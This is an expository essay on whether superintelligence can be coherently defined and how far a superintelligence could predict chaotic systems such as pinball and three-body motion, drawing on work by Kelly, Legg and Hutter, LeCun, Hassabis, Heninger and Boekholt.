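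Having more minds would not help much with the tasks that the sceptics emphasise. If a search doubles in size with each added unit, ten trillion minds sharing it could handle a problem only about 43 units larger than one mind could. They could also forecast a chaotic system only slightly further ahead. But they could write software, run laboratories and manage companies on a scale that no human organisation could match. Nothing in chaos theory or complexity theory rules out such a workforce. The commenter simply assumes that one can eventually be built, which would depend on whether there were enough chips, energy and robots.

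## Whether superintelligence can be defined

The arguments about chaos and computation assume that one mind can be far more intelligent than another. Kevin Kelly (2017) disputes this in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an article for WIRED. Kelly thinks intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, which different animals have in different proportions. A squirrel, for instance, can remember where it put several thousand acorns. Nobody has a scientific way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

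### Better at every task, or better on average

Comparing two minds does not always require a single scale. Suppose examiners mark the best human specialists and two imaginary AI systems out of 100 on three tasks:

| Task | Best human | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing illness | 70 | 90 | 75 |
| Writing software | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Negotiating contracts | 65 | 70 | 40 |

System A beats the best human at all three tasks, however much importance we give to each. To establish this, we need a way to compare performances within each task, but we do not need to know whether a mark in diagnosis is worth as much as a mark in negotiation.

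Whether A is better than B does depend on the weights. If the tasks count equally, A averages 80 and B averages 70. If software counts for 80% and the other tasks for 10% each, A still averages 80 but B averages 87.5. Neither system is more intelligent until somebody chooses the weights, so Kelly is right about comparisons of this kind.

An average can also hide a weakness. With equal weights, B beats the human specialists by 70 to 65, although it negotiates very badly. The ordinary definition of superintelligence avoids this problem because it requires superiority in virtually all domains, not a higher average. People might still disagree about whether a machine with one or two weaknesses qualifies, but that does not make the clear cases doubtful.

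Kelly's forecast relies on a comparison like the one between A and the human specialists. He expects AIs to exceed us in many ways, but says that "no one entity will do all we do better", just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He is in effect predicting that nobody will build a superintelligence, and that prediction can be true only if the idea of superintelligence makes sense.

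A single number measures intelligence better in people than in animals or machines. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing and predict academic success well. But an IQ score only compares a person with other people, and some tests include memory and arithmetic tasks that are trivial for a computer.

### Whether "intelligence" is too loose a word

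Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that "intelligence" corresponds to nothing in mathematics or computer science, so nobody can prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test whether a system has it. "Hard", by contrast, has a precise meaning in complexity theory, and hard problems obstruct every computer, however clever its software. Adams would rather discuss AI in terms of hardness. He even suggests confining dangerous AIs behind hard problems, as cryptographers use them to protect messages.

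Hardness cannot replace the concept of intelligence, because it is a property of problems and not of the people or machines that try to solve them. It doesn't help us decide which of two chess players is stronger. A concept can also be useful without theorems. Doctors can often tell which of two patients is healthier, though nobody has a mathematical definition of health.

Another objection is that "superintelligence" is the wrong name for what AI researchers have in mind. They describe machines that think faster, remember more, share what they learn and run in many copies. On this view, such improvements give a mind better equipment but don't change the kind of thinking it does. In one version of the argument, there are eight basic ways of coping with a constraint, and a machine could use them more efficiently but never find a ninth. In this version, a machine could also explain anything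 it understood to a person who had enough time.

At most, this argument counts against quality superintelligence, one of Bostrom's three forms. His speed and collective forms come largely from better equipment, and the ordinary definition of superintelligence concerns what a mind achieves, not how it works. The phrase "enough time" also covers very large differences in speed. With enough time and paper, a patient child could work through every step of a chess program by hand, so by this standard the program is no better at chess than the child. Yet the child would need more than a lifetime to choose one move. When a task has a deadline, extra speed and memory can determine whether it gets done.

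### The no free lunch theorem

Kelly also argues that a mind built to do everything would do nothing as well as a specialist. The no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to support this. Under the theorem, no method of searching for a solution beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

A prospector has ten sites to dig, each of which either contains gold or does not. If all 1,024 possible arrangements of the gold are equally likely, any given site has a 50% chance of containing gold, whatever the prospector has found elsewhere. Digging next to the last find therefore works no better than digging at random or as far away as possible. With any of these methods, three digs at different sites produce 1.5 finds on average.

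But real gold often lies in seams. If arrangements with gold close together are more common than the rest, a prospector who digs near the last find will do better than one who digs at random. As the theorem requires, the method still fails when the gold is scattered, but this happens less often. The theorem gives every arrangement the same weight. When there are many sites, almost all arrangements look like random noise, and nobody could learn anything from experience in a world like that.

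An essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective uses the theorem to argue against superintelligence. The essay concedes that the theorem doesn't account for how likely each problem is, and relies instead on a looser principle, that a mind or organism that gets better at one thing gets worse at something else. It argues that no single brain could play perfect Go, tell funny stories and factor enormous numbers, just as no animal could both tolerate more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas.

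One reader replies that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, despite the no-free-lunch theorems. There may be a point beyond which getting better at one task means getting worse at another, but people could be a long way from it. Someone who has never exercised can get better at both running and weightlifting, whereas an Olympic athlete may have to choose between them. Since the essay appeared in 2017, its author has acknowledged that single AI systems now do very well at several tasks, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

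### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

The theorem came up again in December 2025, when two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He says people are bad at chess, for example, because they cannot remember enough of the possible continuations.

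Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, because of the no free lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he said that the brain and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any step-by-step procedure, and that with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

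LeCun and three colleagues answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines. Even if brains are, they argue, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People seem general to themselves, in their view, because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

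Hassabis and LeCun agree more than their language suggests, since both accept that real minds are finite and partly specialised. Hassabis calls a mind general because of what it could learn with unlimited time and memory, while LeCun refuses to use the word because of what a mind can learn within its actual limits. Hassabis's sense does not help define superintelligence, because an old home computer with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, and nothing could be more general than that in this sense. One mind can therefore be superior to another only in what it can do with limited resources.

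Goldfeder and colleagues reject general intelligence, but the goal they propose for AI research is close to superintelligence in the ordinary sense. Their "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and could learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect specialized systems to do best, and say that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. But the ordinary definition of superintelligence doesn't require one all-purpose program, so a team of specialized programs that together far outperformed people would be a collective superintelligence.

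### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, robots and software. They start from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing an action in every situation.
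- *μ* is an environment, such as a maze or a game, that a computer program could generate. The sum (Σ) covers all such environments.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment to a chosen reference machine, which is an idealised programmable computer.

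Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is therefore a weighted average of its success in every environment, with simpler environments given more weight. Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so one that takes 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. One reason to doubt it is that preferring simple explanations does not imply that success in simple environments matters most. Under these weights, if describing a hospital takes 100 bits more than describing a children's game, skill at running the hospital counts about 10⁻³⁰ times as much as skill at the game.

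The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described in 2000. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, and gives simpler ones higher probabilities. After each observation, it raises the probabilities of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. It then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward across the environments that remain possible. AIXI at least partly answers Adams, since mathematicians have proved theorems about it. If the formula worked as intended, it would also give "superintelligent" an absolute meaning.

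### Two objections to the universal score

Nobody could ever build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculations. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of these run forever, and no algorithm can identify all the ones that do. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that the score is only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can produce better and better estimates without ever finishing.

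An ideal can be a useful standard even if nobody can build it. Engineers compare real engines with an ideal engine that nobody can build, though they can at least calculate its efficiency. But AIXI is also a poor guide to which systems would do best on Earth, because it starts with no particular knowledge of our world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system would be a better driver, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

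The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Suppose a maze takes 3 bits to describe on one machine and 8 on another, while a card game takes 8 bits on the first and 3 on the second. An agent that is perfect in the maze and useless at cards scores 1/8 on the first machine but only 1/256 on the second. An agent with the opposite talents gets the opposite scores. As with systems A and B, the ranking depends on weights that someone has to choose.

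Hutter himself helped to show how much the choice of reference machine can matter, though he and Leike note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that it matters little for pure prediction. Any reference machine can imitate another with a translation program, so changing the machine alters the length of every description by at most a fixed number of bits. A predictor that starts with the wrong weights makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because it sees what happens whether or not its prediction was right.

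An agent that acts may never find out that it is wrong. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that makes AIXI give a high probability to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows certain rules, such as "always do nothing", but never rewards it again once it breaks them. AIXI therefore follows the rules, and while it does, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so it gets no evidence that breaking them is safe. It breaks them only if it expects almost no reward from following them. As a result, AIXI can score near the bottom of the scale when a different machine sets the weights, while an agent that always does nothing can score near the top.

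Nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which reference machines are "natural", which prevents the obvious remedy of requiring one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers accepting only machines that a short program can translate to and from some standard machine, but choosing the standard raises the same problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI's failures become less serious if it explores more. Exploration might reveal that a threat is false, but the weights would remain in the formula.

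Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, blames the more general mistake of thinking of an AI as pure software. Software does nothing until hardware interprets it, and the same program may succeed with one interpreter and fail with another. Bennett compares the idea of an intelligent program to Descartes's idea of an immaterial mind controlling a body. He instead treats the AI as part of its environment and defines intelligence as the ability to generalise efficiently from examples. The best policy is then the least specific one that still gives the right answers. Bennett derives from this an upper limit on intelligence that he considers objective, though no finite system could reach it.

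Bennett's result assumes that all tasks are equally likely, because otherwise the environment would favour some goals over others. But equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and the prospector's example suggests that it may be a poor one for a world with structure. Bennett makes a good case for judging whole systems instead of programs, but he has not found a way to rank them without deciding which tasks count.

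### Levels of computational power

Another approach is to grade minds by the hardest kind of problem they could solve in principle. Logicians arrange undecidable questions in an endless series of levels called the arithmetical hierarchy. The first level includes whether a given program ever stops, and the second includes whether a program runs forever on some input. A device that could answer every first-level question would still get some second-level questions wrong.

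One proposal puts the upper limit of human intelligence at the second level and calls anything above it superintelligence. Faster computers could never reach the second level, because the difficulty of some problems there grows faster than any computable function. The proposal ranks people above any ordinary computer because it models minds as systems that keep evolving without following one fixed program. Nobody has shown that real people can answer undecidable questions in every case. The definition also differs greatly from what most people mean by superintelligence, since an ordinary computer that cured every disease and won every negotiation would still rank below a human being.

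### Which meanings survive

The ability to solve any problem is a clear enough idea, but undecidable problems make it unattainable. A universal score is possible only in a weaker form, in which people choose a set of tasks and weights and rank systems by the result. A different choice might give a different ranking.

Superintelligence can be defined as outperforming humans at each task, without a single scale of intelligence, provided the list of tasks is limited. Leike and Hutter prove that across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. Whenever two agents would act differently, one can construct an environment that rewards the first and penalizes the second. A superintelligence would therefore do worse than a person, or even a worm, in some environments. The ordinary definition allows for this because it refers to the domains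 in which people work and compete, and few of those penalize competent behavior.

A definition may be coherent even if nothing could ever meet it. A machine could greatly exceed people in virtually all domains only if human performance left enough room for improvement in virtually all of them, and the amount of room surely varies. Bennett doubts, for example, that making people more intelligent would improve their driving.

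## How far ahead chaotic motion can be predicted

For a chaotic system, we can calculate how much a forecaster could improve if we know how fast errors grow, how accurately the forecaster knows the starting state and how large an error is acceptable.

### The prediction horizon

Suppose a forecaster's measurement of a chaotic system is wrong by a small amount *d*. If the system's Lyapunov time is *L*, the error after a time *t* is roughly

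*d* × e^(*t*/*L*)

where e is about 2.7. The forecast fails when the error reaches *D*, the largest that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *L* × ln(*D*/*d*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *D* is about the error one would make by guessing from long-run averages, *t* is the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast stays better than such a guess.

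Better measurement helps so little because the horizon grows with the logarithm of the ratio of *D* to *d*. Making the starting error a million times smaller adds *L* × ln(1,000,000), or about 14 Lyapunov times, however good the measurement already was. Doubling the horizon requires squaring the ratio. If the starting error is a millionth of the tolerable error, the horizon is about 14 Lyapunov times. Extending it to 28 requires a starting error of a trillionth of the tolerable error, and extending it to 55 requires a trillionth of a trillionth.

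Fourteen Lyapunov times can still be a long time. Boekholt and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5 million years for the Lyapunov time of the solar system. By the formula, a millionfold improvement in measurement would extend a forecast of the planets' positions by nearly 70 million years. The same improvement would extend a forecast of a pinball's path by about nine bounces.

The formula is approximate because it treats the growth rate as constant, whereas in real systems errors grow quickly at some times and slowly at others. It also stops applying once the error is about as large as the system itself, because the error then cannot grow any further.

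### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger's estimate of 12 bounces comes from an idealised table with three round disks at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The table is flat and has no friction, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Heninger compares two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart:

1. The disk is curved, so the balls hit it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions. If the disk has radius *R*, the two directions differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*.
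2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives. Turning the surface therefore turns the outgoing path by twice as much, and the two paths now spread apart at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*.
3. Each ball travels at least the gap *g* between two disks before it hits the next one. By then the paths are at least 2*g*/*R* times as far apart as they were at first.

Heninger takes *R* as 2 centimetres and *g* as 5 centimetres, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. The factor is larger for glancing hits, and is 10 when the ball strikes the disk 60 degrees round from the point of a head-on hit.

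An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres wide. Twelve bounces multiply an error of that size by 5¹², or about 244 million, which makes it 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball were heading for the centre of the next disk, the other would miss it completely. The same calculation gives the horizon for other starting errors:

| Starting error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
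|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | 3 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |
| 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres | 22 |
| The Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres) | 47 |

Measuring position to within a Planck length instead of the width of an atom would be more than a trillion trillion times as accurate, but it would extend the prediction by only 35 bounces. No instrument could reach that accuracy. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) notes that in some theories of quantum gravity, nothing can distinguish two locations less than a Planck length apart.

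Quantum mechanics sets a limit well before the Planck length, though not quite where Heninger puts it. Heninger says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to position the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. The principle says that the uncertainty in an object's position times the uncertainty in its momentum is at least about 5 × 10⁻³⁵, in SI units. Momentum is mass times velocity, so a heavy object can have both a very precise position and a very precise velocity. Fixing the position of an 80-gram steel ball to the width of an atom makes its velocity uncertain by less than 10⁻²³ metres per second, which is far too little to matter.

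For a ball moving at a metre per second, the best compromise between precision in position and precision in velocity is to know the position to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces to be predicted, as in the table. But in a real machine, even knowing the position to the width of an atom is a generous assumption, because the ball and the disks are slightly rough and their atoms constantly vibrate. Heninger's conclusion therefore still holds, since no intelligence could predict more than a couple of dozen bounces of a ball that nobody touches.

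Describing the ball itself by quantum mechanics doesn't make its motion easier to predict. Heninger explains that the ball has a wave function, which gives the probability of finding it in each place. At first the wave function is a narrow packet that follows the ordinary path, but it widens at the same rate as the error in the ordinary calculation. A packet that starts as wide as an atom is several centimetres wide after 12 bounces, and a bounce or two later it covers the whole table. A superintelligence could calculate these probabilities, but it could not use them to predict where the ball will turn up.

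### Why Sundman's exact solution is useless

Three-body motion is hard to predict even though Sundman's series gives a formula for it. *Sur la solution de Sundman du problème des trois corps* (Henkel, 2001) describes how Sundman constructed the series and why nobody uses it.

A power series expresses a quantity as a sum of rising powers of some variable. It can fail to converge if the motion has a singularity, a point where the equations break down. For three bodies, the singularities are collisions. Sundman first replaced time with a new variable, *ω*, chosen so that the motion continues smoothly through a collision of two bodies. He then showed that all three bodies can collide at once only if the system has no net rotation. As a result, for every system that does rotate, a strip of known width around the real values of *ω* contains no singularities.

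The second step was to replace *ω* with another variable, *τ*, which runs from −1 in the infinite past to 1 in the infinite future. A series in powers of *τ* converges everywhere between these limits, so it gives the positions of the bodies at every moment.

The squeezing also makes the series converge extremely slowly. At late times *τ* is just below 1, so its powers shrink slowly. If *τ* is 0.999, for example, they take about 7,000 terms to drop below a thousandth. As *ω* increases, the gap between *τ* and 1 shrinks exponentially, so the number of terms needed grows exponentially. *The three-body problem* (2015), a review, says that the series takes millions of terms to follow one body for an insignificantly short time. *Some insights from total collapse* (Volchan, 2008) cites a 1933 estimate that matching the precision of astronomical measurements would take about 10 to the power 8,000,000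 terms.

Henkel also corrects the popular belief that Poincaré proved the three-body problem insoluble. Ten quantities, including the total energy, are known to stay constant as the bodies move. In 1887 Heinrich Bruns proved that every other conserved quantity of a certain algebraic kind is a combination of these ten, and Poincaré extended the result to a wider class. These results rule out one way of solving the equations, but Sundman found another.

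Computers do without the series, so the existence of an exact formula tells us very little about how well anyone can predict.

### Running three bodies backwards

Newton's equations work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so Boekholt and colleagues could test their simulations by running them backwards. If the bodies did not return to where they had started, chaos must have magnified small errors.

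For each system, they calculated an amplification factor, the amount by which a small error grows before the trio breaks up. If the factor is 10²⁰, the simulation must be accurate to about one part in 10²⁰ for the bodies to return. They improved the accuracy in stages, from one part in a million to one part in 10⁷⁰, and stored each number to about 300 decimal places. An average run took 7 hours and the longest took a month. The share of systems that failed to return, *f*, depended on the error allowed, *ε*, according to

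log₁₀ *f* = 0.029 × log₁₀ *ε* + 0.15

The error in this formula comes from the computer, but Boekholt and colleagues point out that a physical disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. We can therefore use the formula to estimate how well an astronomer could predict such systems. Someone who knew the starting positions to one part in ten billion would be unable to predict about 72% of them up to their break-up. Measurements a million times better would reduce that share to about 49%, and another millionfold improvement would reduce it only to about 32%.

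The estimate for black holes comes from the same formula. A Planck length is about 10⁻⁵¹ parsecs, and an error of that size gives just under 5%.

Those systems all started from rest, so they had no net rotation. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023) simulated 12 groups of 2,048 systems with different amounts of rotation. The groups with the most rotation were the least predictable, partly because these trios lasted longer, so errors had more time to grow. The result surprised the researchers, since astronomers might expect rotation to make a trio more predictable because it tends to keep the bodies apart. For black holes about a parsec apart, the share that would be unpredictable even with Planck-length accuracy rose from 5% to about 30%.

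The share also rises as the system gets smaller. It reached 37% for trios of asteroids and 49% for trios of dust grains, because a Planck-length error does not have to grow as much to become as large as the system. These figures assume that disturbances of about a Planck length exist and that Newton's laws magnify them in the usual way, but nobody has tested physics at that scale.

The rest of the universe is a larger source of uncertainty. Every outside body pulls on the three bodies slightly unequally, and Boekholt and Portegies Zwart find that in most cases this disturbs them more than a Planck-length error would. By their formula, black holes a parsec apart would be disturbed by about one part in 10³⁰ of their pull on one another even by an object with their combined mass ten billion parsecs away, a distance comparable to the radius of the observable universe. That is still 10²¹ times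 as large as the Planck-length error. To remove this uncertainty, a forecaster would have to know the positions of distant galaxies as well as those of the three black holes.

### Missing information and missing computation

These limits come from ignorance of the world's present state, not from a shortage of computing power. To see how much computation chaos alone requires, suppose a forecaster knew the starting positions and velocities to as many digits as the calculation required.

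Chaos would then make the calculation longer, but not hopelessly long. Rounding errors in the last digit grow tenfold about every 2.3 Lyapunov times. To follow the motion for twice as long, the computer must therefore carry about twice as many digits and take about twice as many steps. Multiplying numbers with twice as many digits takes about four times as much work by the method taught in schools, so the whole calculation takes roughly eight times as much. The work therefore grows roughly as the cube of the time simulated, or perhaps a little faster, because each step also has to be more accurate. This growth is polynomial, unlike the exponential growth that makes it hopeless to check every delivery route.

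This is an estimate, not a theorem, and it assumes the bodies do not come arbitrarily close together. The simulations by Boekholt and Portegies Zwart support it. Even among the most chaotic trios of a given lifetime, doubling the lifetime multiplied the number of digits lost by only 1.6 to 1.8.

This is consistent with a theorem about the three-body problem. *The computational complexity of the initial value problem* (Vasiliev and Pavlov, 2017) proves that the computation needed to solve the problem cannot be bounded by any polynomial in the number of digits needed to write down the time. A thousand years takes four digits to write and a million years takes seven. For two bodies, a computer can use a formula to jump straight to the answer, so a forecast for a million years ahead takes little more computation than one for a thousand. The theorem shows that no algorithm can do this for three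 bodies in general. It does not rule out working through the million years with an amount of computation that grows as a modest power of the time.

Their proof depends on how much information the starting positions contain. It uses a case in which two bodies of equal mass orbit each other on slightly elongated paths. A third body, too light to affect them, moves up and down along a line through the midpoint between them, at right angles to the plane of their orbits. Each time the light body crosses the plane, one can record how many orbits the heavy pair has completed since the last crossing. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Alexeyev had proved that every sequence of whole numbers can occur, as long as none of them is too small.

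The number of possible histories therefore grows exponentially with time. To find out which one will occur, an algorithm has to read a number of digits of the starting positions that is roughly proportional to how far ahead it predicts. An algorithm whose running time was polynomial in the number of digits needed to write down the prediction time would stop before reading enough digits of the starting positions. No cleverer method could avoid this, because the unread digits determine the answer.

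Some difficulties remain even with exact data. Vasiliev and Pavlov give the example of two bodies thrown straight at each other. Even the smallest sideways deviation prevents a collision, and a computer that reads the starting positions one digit at a time can never rule out a deviation in the next digit, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether the bodies will collide.

The estimate also assumes a small, fixed number of bodies and forces that are easy to calculate. With a million stars, a simple program has to calculate the pull between about 500 billion pairs at every step. The electrons in a molecule, Naam's example, are even harder to simulate. Computing power can be the main obstacle there even when the starting state is known, whereas the main obstacle for three stars or a pinball is measurement.

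### Would a powerful AI see only slightly further?

Amodei expects a powerful AI to see "only marginally further ahead" in the general case. He explains in a footnote that errors grow exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power would extend the forecast only slightly, and that in practice measurement error may reduce the gain further.

For three bodies, Amodei's explanation overstates the importance of computing power. If the computation needed grows as the cube of the time predicted, a computer a million times as powerful could predict the motion about 100 times as far ahead from exact starting data. In practice the gain is small, but only because nobody has exact starting data. A neural network that reproduced the simulation in a fraction of the time would be limited by the same inexact data. The explanation fits weather forecasting better, since extra computing power there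 also allows a more detailed model of the atmosphere.

His conclusion is about right when the forecaster already has good measurements. If the starting error is a trillionth of the tolerable error, the horizon is about 28 Lyapunov times, and measuring a million times more precisely extends it by only half. If the measurements are poor, an AI that designed better instruments could extend the horizon by a much larger proportion. A pinball player who can aim to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, while an AI that could aim to the width of an atom could predict 12. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might be better than people at predicting the ball's position after eight bounces. These gains are limited, however, because physics limits how precisely any instrument can measure.

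Amodei's phrase "in the general case" also matters, because the motion of three bodies is not always chaotic. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) maps how the outcome of a three-body encounter depends on its starting conditions. The map contains regular regions among the chaotic ones, and in the regular regions a small change at the start does not change the outcome. Smaller regular regions appear inside the chaotic ones at every magnification examined. The most magnified map, made from 102,400 simulations with neighbouring starting positions only 1/320 of a Planck length apart, still contains both kinds of region.

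Inside a large regular region, ordinary measurements are enough to predict the outcome, even without a superintelligence. If a region is narrower than the measurement error, no forecaster can tell whether the system is inside it or in the chaos next to it. A superintelligence could gain most from regions of intermediate size, which are too small for today's instruments to identify but large enough for better ones.

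Errors grow unevenly even in a chaotic trio. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart compared trios that all lasted about 100 crossing times, where a crossing time is how long a body typically takes to cross the system. In the most predictable trio, one body spent more than 40 crossing times on a long excursion far from the other two. Errors grew slowly while it was away and jumped when all three came close together again. A forecaster who knew that a long excursion was beginning could therefore predict the motion much further ahead than the average Lyapunov time suggests, though usually not past the body's return.

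## What can be known about a chaotic system without its exact path

In *The simplest complexity*, a history of the three-body problem, Kol (2025) argues that the general formula mathematicians looked for does not exist. Astronomers can still say how encounters between three stars usually end.

### The odds of each break-up

Three stars of similar mass that come close together almost always end by throwing one star out. The other two remain in orbit around each other as a binary. Stone and Leigh (2019), in *A Statistical Solution to the Chaotic, Non-Hierarchical Three-Body Problem*, derived the odds of each possible ending from the masses, the total energy and the angular momentum, which measures the trio's net rotation. Their method uses phase space, the set of all possible combinations of positions and velocities:

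1. The trio's energy and angular momentum never change, so only combinations with the right totals are possible.
2. Stone and Leigh assume that chaos mixes the motion thoroughly, so that all these combinations are equally likely when the trio breaks up. Physicists call this the ergodic hypothesis. It means that, apart from the fixed totals, the way the encounter began no longer matters.
3. The probability of an ending is its share of the available phase space. Seven is the likeliest total of two dice for the same reason, since more combinations produce it than any other total.

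For a trio with no net rotation, the probability that the binary ends up with energy *E* is proportional to |*E*|^(−7/2). A more tightly bound binary releases more energy, so the third star leaves faster. The formula implies that in about 18% of break-ups, the third star leaves with at least as much energy as it would have taken to pull the original trio apart, and in only 0.3% with at least nine times that much.

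Stone and Leigh also predict the shape of the binary's orbit, measured by its eccentricity, which runs from 0 for a circle to almost 1 for a long, thin ellipse. Their formulas imply that 48% of binaries have an eccentricity above 0.9 if the trio had no net rotation, but 22% if it was rotating strongly.

Stone and Leigh tested the theory on three sets of about 100,000 simulated encounters between a binary and a single star, all of equal mass. In about half of the encounters, the stars separated too quickly for chaos to mix their motions. They therefore counted "scrambles", periods when no two of the stars form a pair. Among encounters with at least two scrambles, the theory matched the simulations very well when the three stars had a lot of rotation and slightly less well when they had little. But the theory does not predict how many encounters will scramble, which astronomers also need to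 know to calculate the odds for every encounter.

*An Analytical, Statistical Approximate Solution for Dissipative and non-Dissipative Binary-Single Stellar Encounters* (Ginat and Perets, 2020) treats an encounter between a binary and a single star as a random walk. After each close approach, one star moves away from the other two. If it is too slow to escape, it falls back for another close approach, and this repeats until a star leaves for good. The model can also include energy that the stars lose, for instance by raising tides on each other.

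Ginat and Perets give a rough formula for which star escapes. The probability that stars of mass *a* and *b* stay together is proportional to

(*ab*)⁴ / (*a* + *b*)^(5/2)

If one of the three stars has half the mass of each of the others, it has about an 80% chance of being the one that escapes. If all three masses are equal, each star has a one in three chance. Once chaos has removed every measurable trace of the starting conditions, a superintelligence would have no better than a one in three chance of predicting which of the equal stars will escape.

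### Regular islands

Many trios do not become so thoroughly mixed. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* reports a million simulated encounters in which a star of 12.5 solar masses fell towards a binary of 15 and 17.5 solar masses. The encounters differed only in the angle of the binary's orbit and the positions of its two stars along it. About 37% started in regular regions, where neighbouring starting conditions lead to the same star escaping. These encounters usually end after a single close approach. With other set-ups, the regular share ranged from 28% to 84%.

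The regular encounters upset the odds:

| Star that escapes | All simulations | Stone and Leigh's theory | Ginat and Perets's rough formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 solar masses | 43% | 64% | 50% |
| 15 solar masses | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| 17.5 solar masses | 27% | 11% | 20% |

The last column comes from putting the three masses into the rough formula, which ignores how much the trio rotates.

When the researchers left out the regular encounters, the sizes and shapes of the surviving orbits agreed well with Stone and Leigh's theory. The theory seems to be less accurate about which star escapes. When the regular cases are subtracted from the published totals, the heaviest star escapes in more than a fifth of the chaotic ones, about twice the predicted share. A later theory by Kol may do better. It calculates the odds from the rate at which trios flow out of the chaotic part of phase space,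 rather than from the volume of that part. *Modeling gravitational few-body problems with TSUNAMI and OKINAMI* (2022) reports that Kol's predictions agree more closely with simulations than those of earlier theories.

The islands make the simple theory less accurate, but they help a forecaster who can locate them. A forecaster who always bets on the lightest star will be right 43% of the time. One who can also recognise the regular cases will predict nearly all of those correctly and, by betting on the lightest star in the rest, will be right about 70% of the time overall. Finding structure in this chaotic problem therefore improves forecasts considerably, provided the measurements are precise enough to show which region a trio is in.

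Estimating the odds doesn't require such precision. The researchers repeated their most magnified set of simulations with an error tolerance 17 orders of magnitude smaller. Each star's share of the escapes changed by less than half a per cent, even though the less accurate runs had missed a quarter of the regular cases.

A purely statistical theory, which leaves out the islands of regular motion, would predict too few black hole mergers. Two black holes orbiting each other merge sooner if their orbit is very elongated. Among the simulated binaries that would merge within ten million years, about three times as many came from regular encounters as from chaotic ones.

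### The neural network that "solved" the three-body problem

*Newton vs the machine* (Breen, Foley and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network trained on a much narrower problem than the general three-body problem. The three bodies had equal masses, started from rest and moved in a single plane, so two numbers were enough to describe each starting arrangement. Several news reports that year nevertheless announced that a neural network had solved the three-body problem 100 million times faster than existing methods.

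Breen and colleagues used Brutus, a very precise conventional solver, to generate 10,000 solutions, which took more than ten days of computing. They trained the network on 9,900 of these and kept 100 to test it. Given a starting arrangement and a time, the network returned the bodies' positions in about a thousandth of a second, about 100,000 times faster than Brutus on average and up to 100 million times in some cases. The best version covered 3.9 time units, each roughly the time a body takes to cross the system. In the examples shown, its average error was at most about a tenth of the starting distance between the outermost body and the system's centre.

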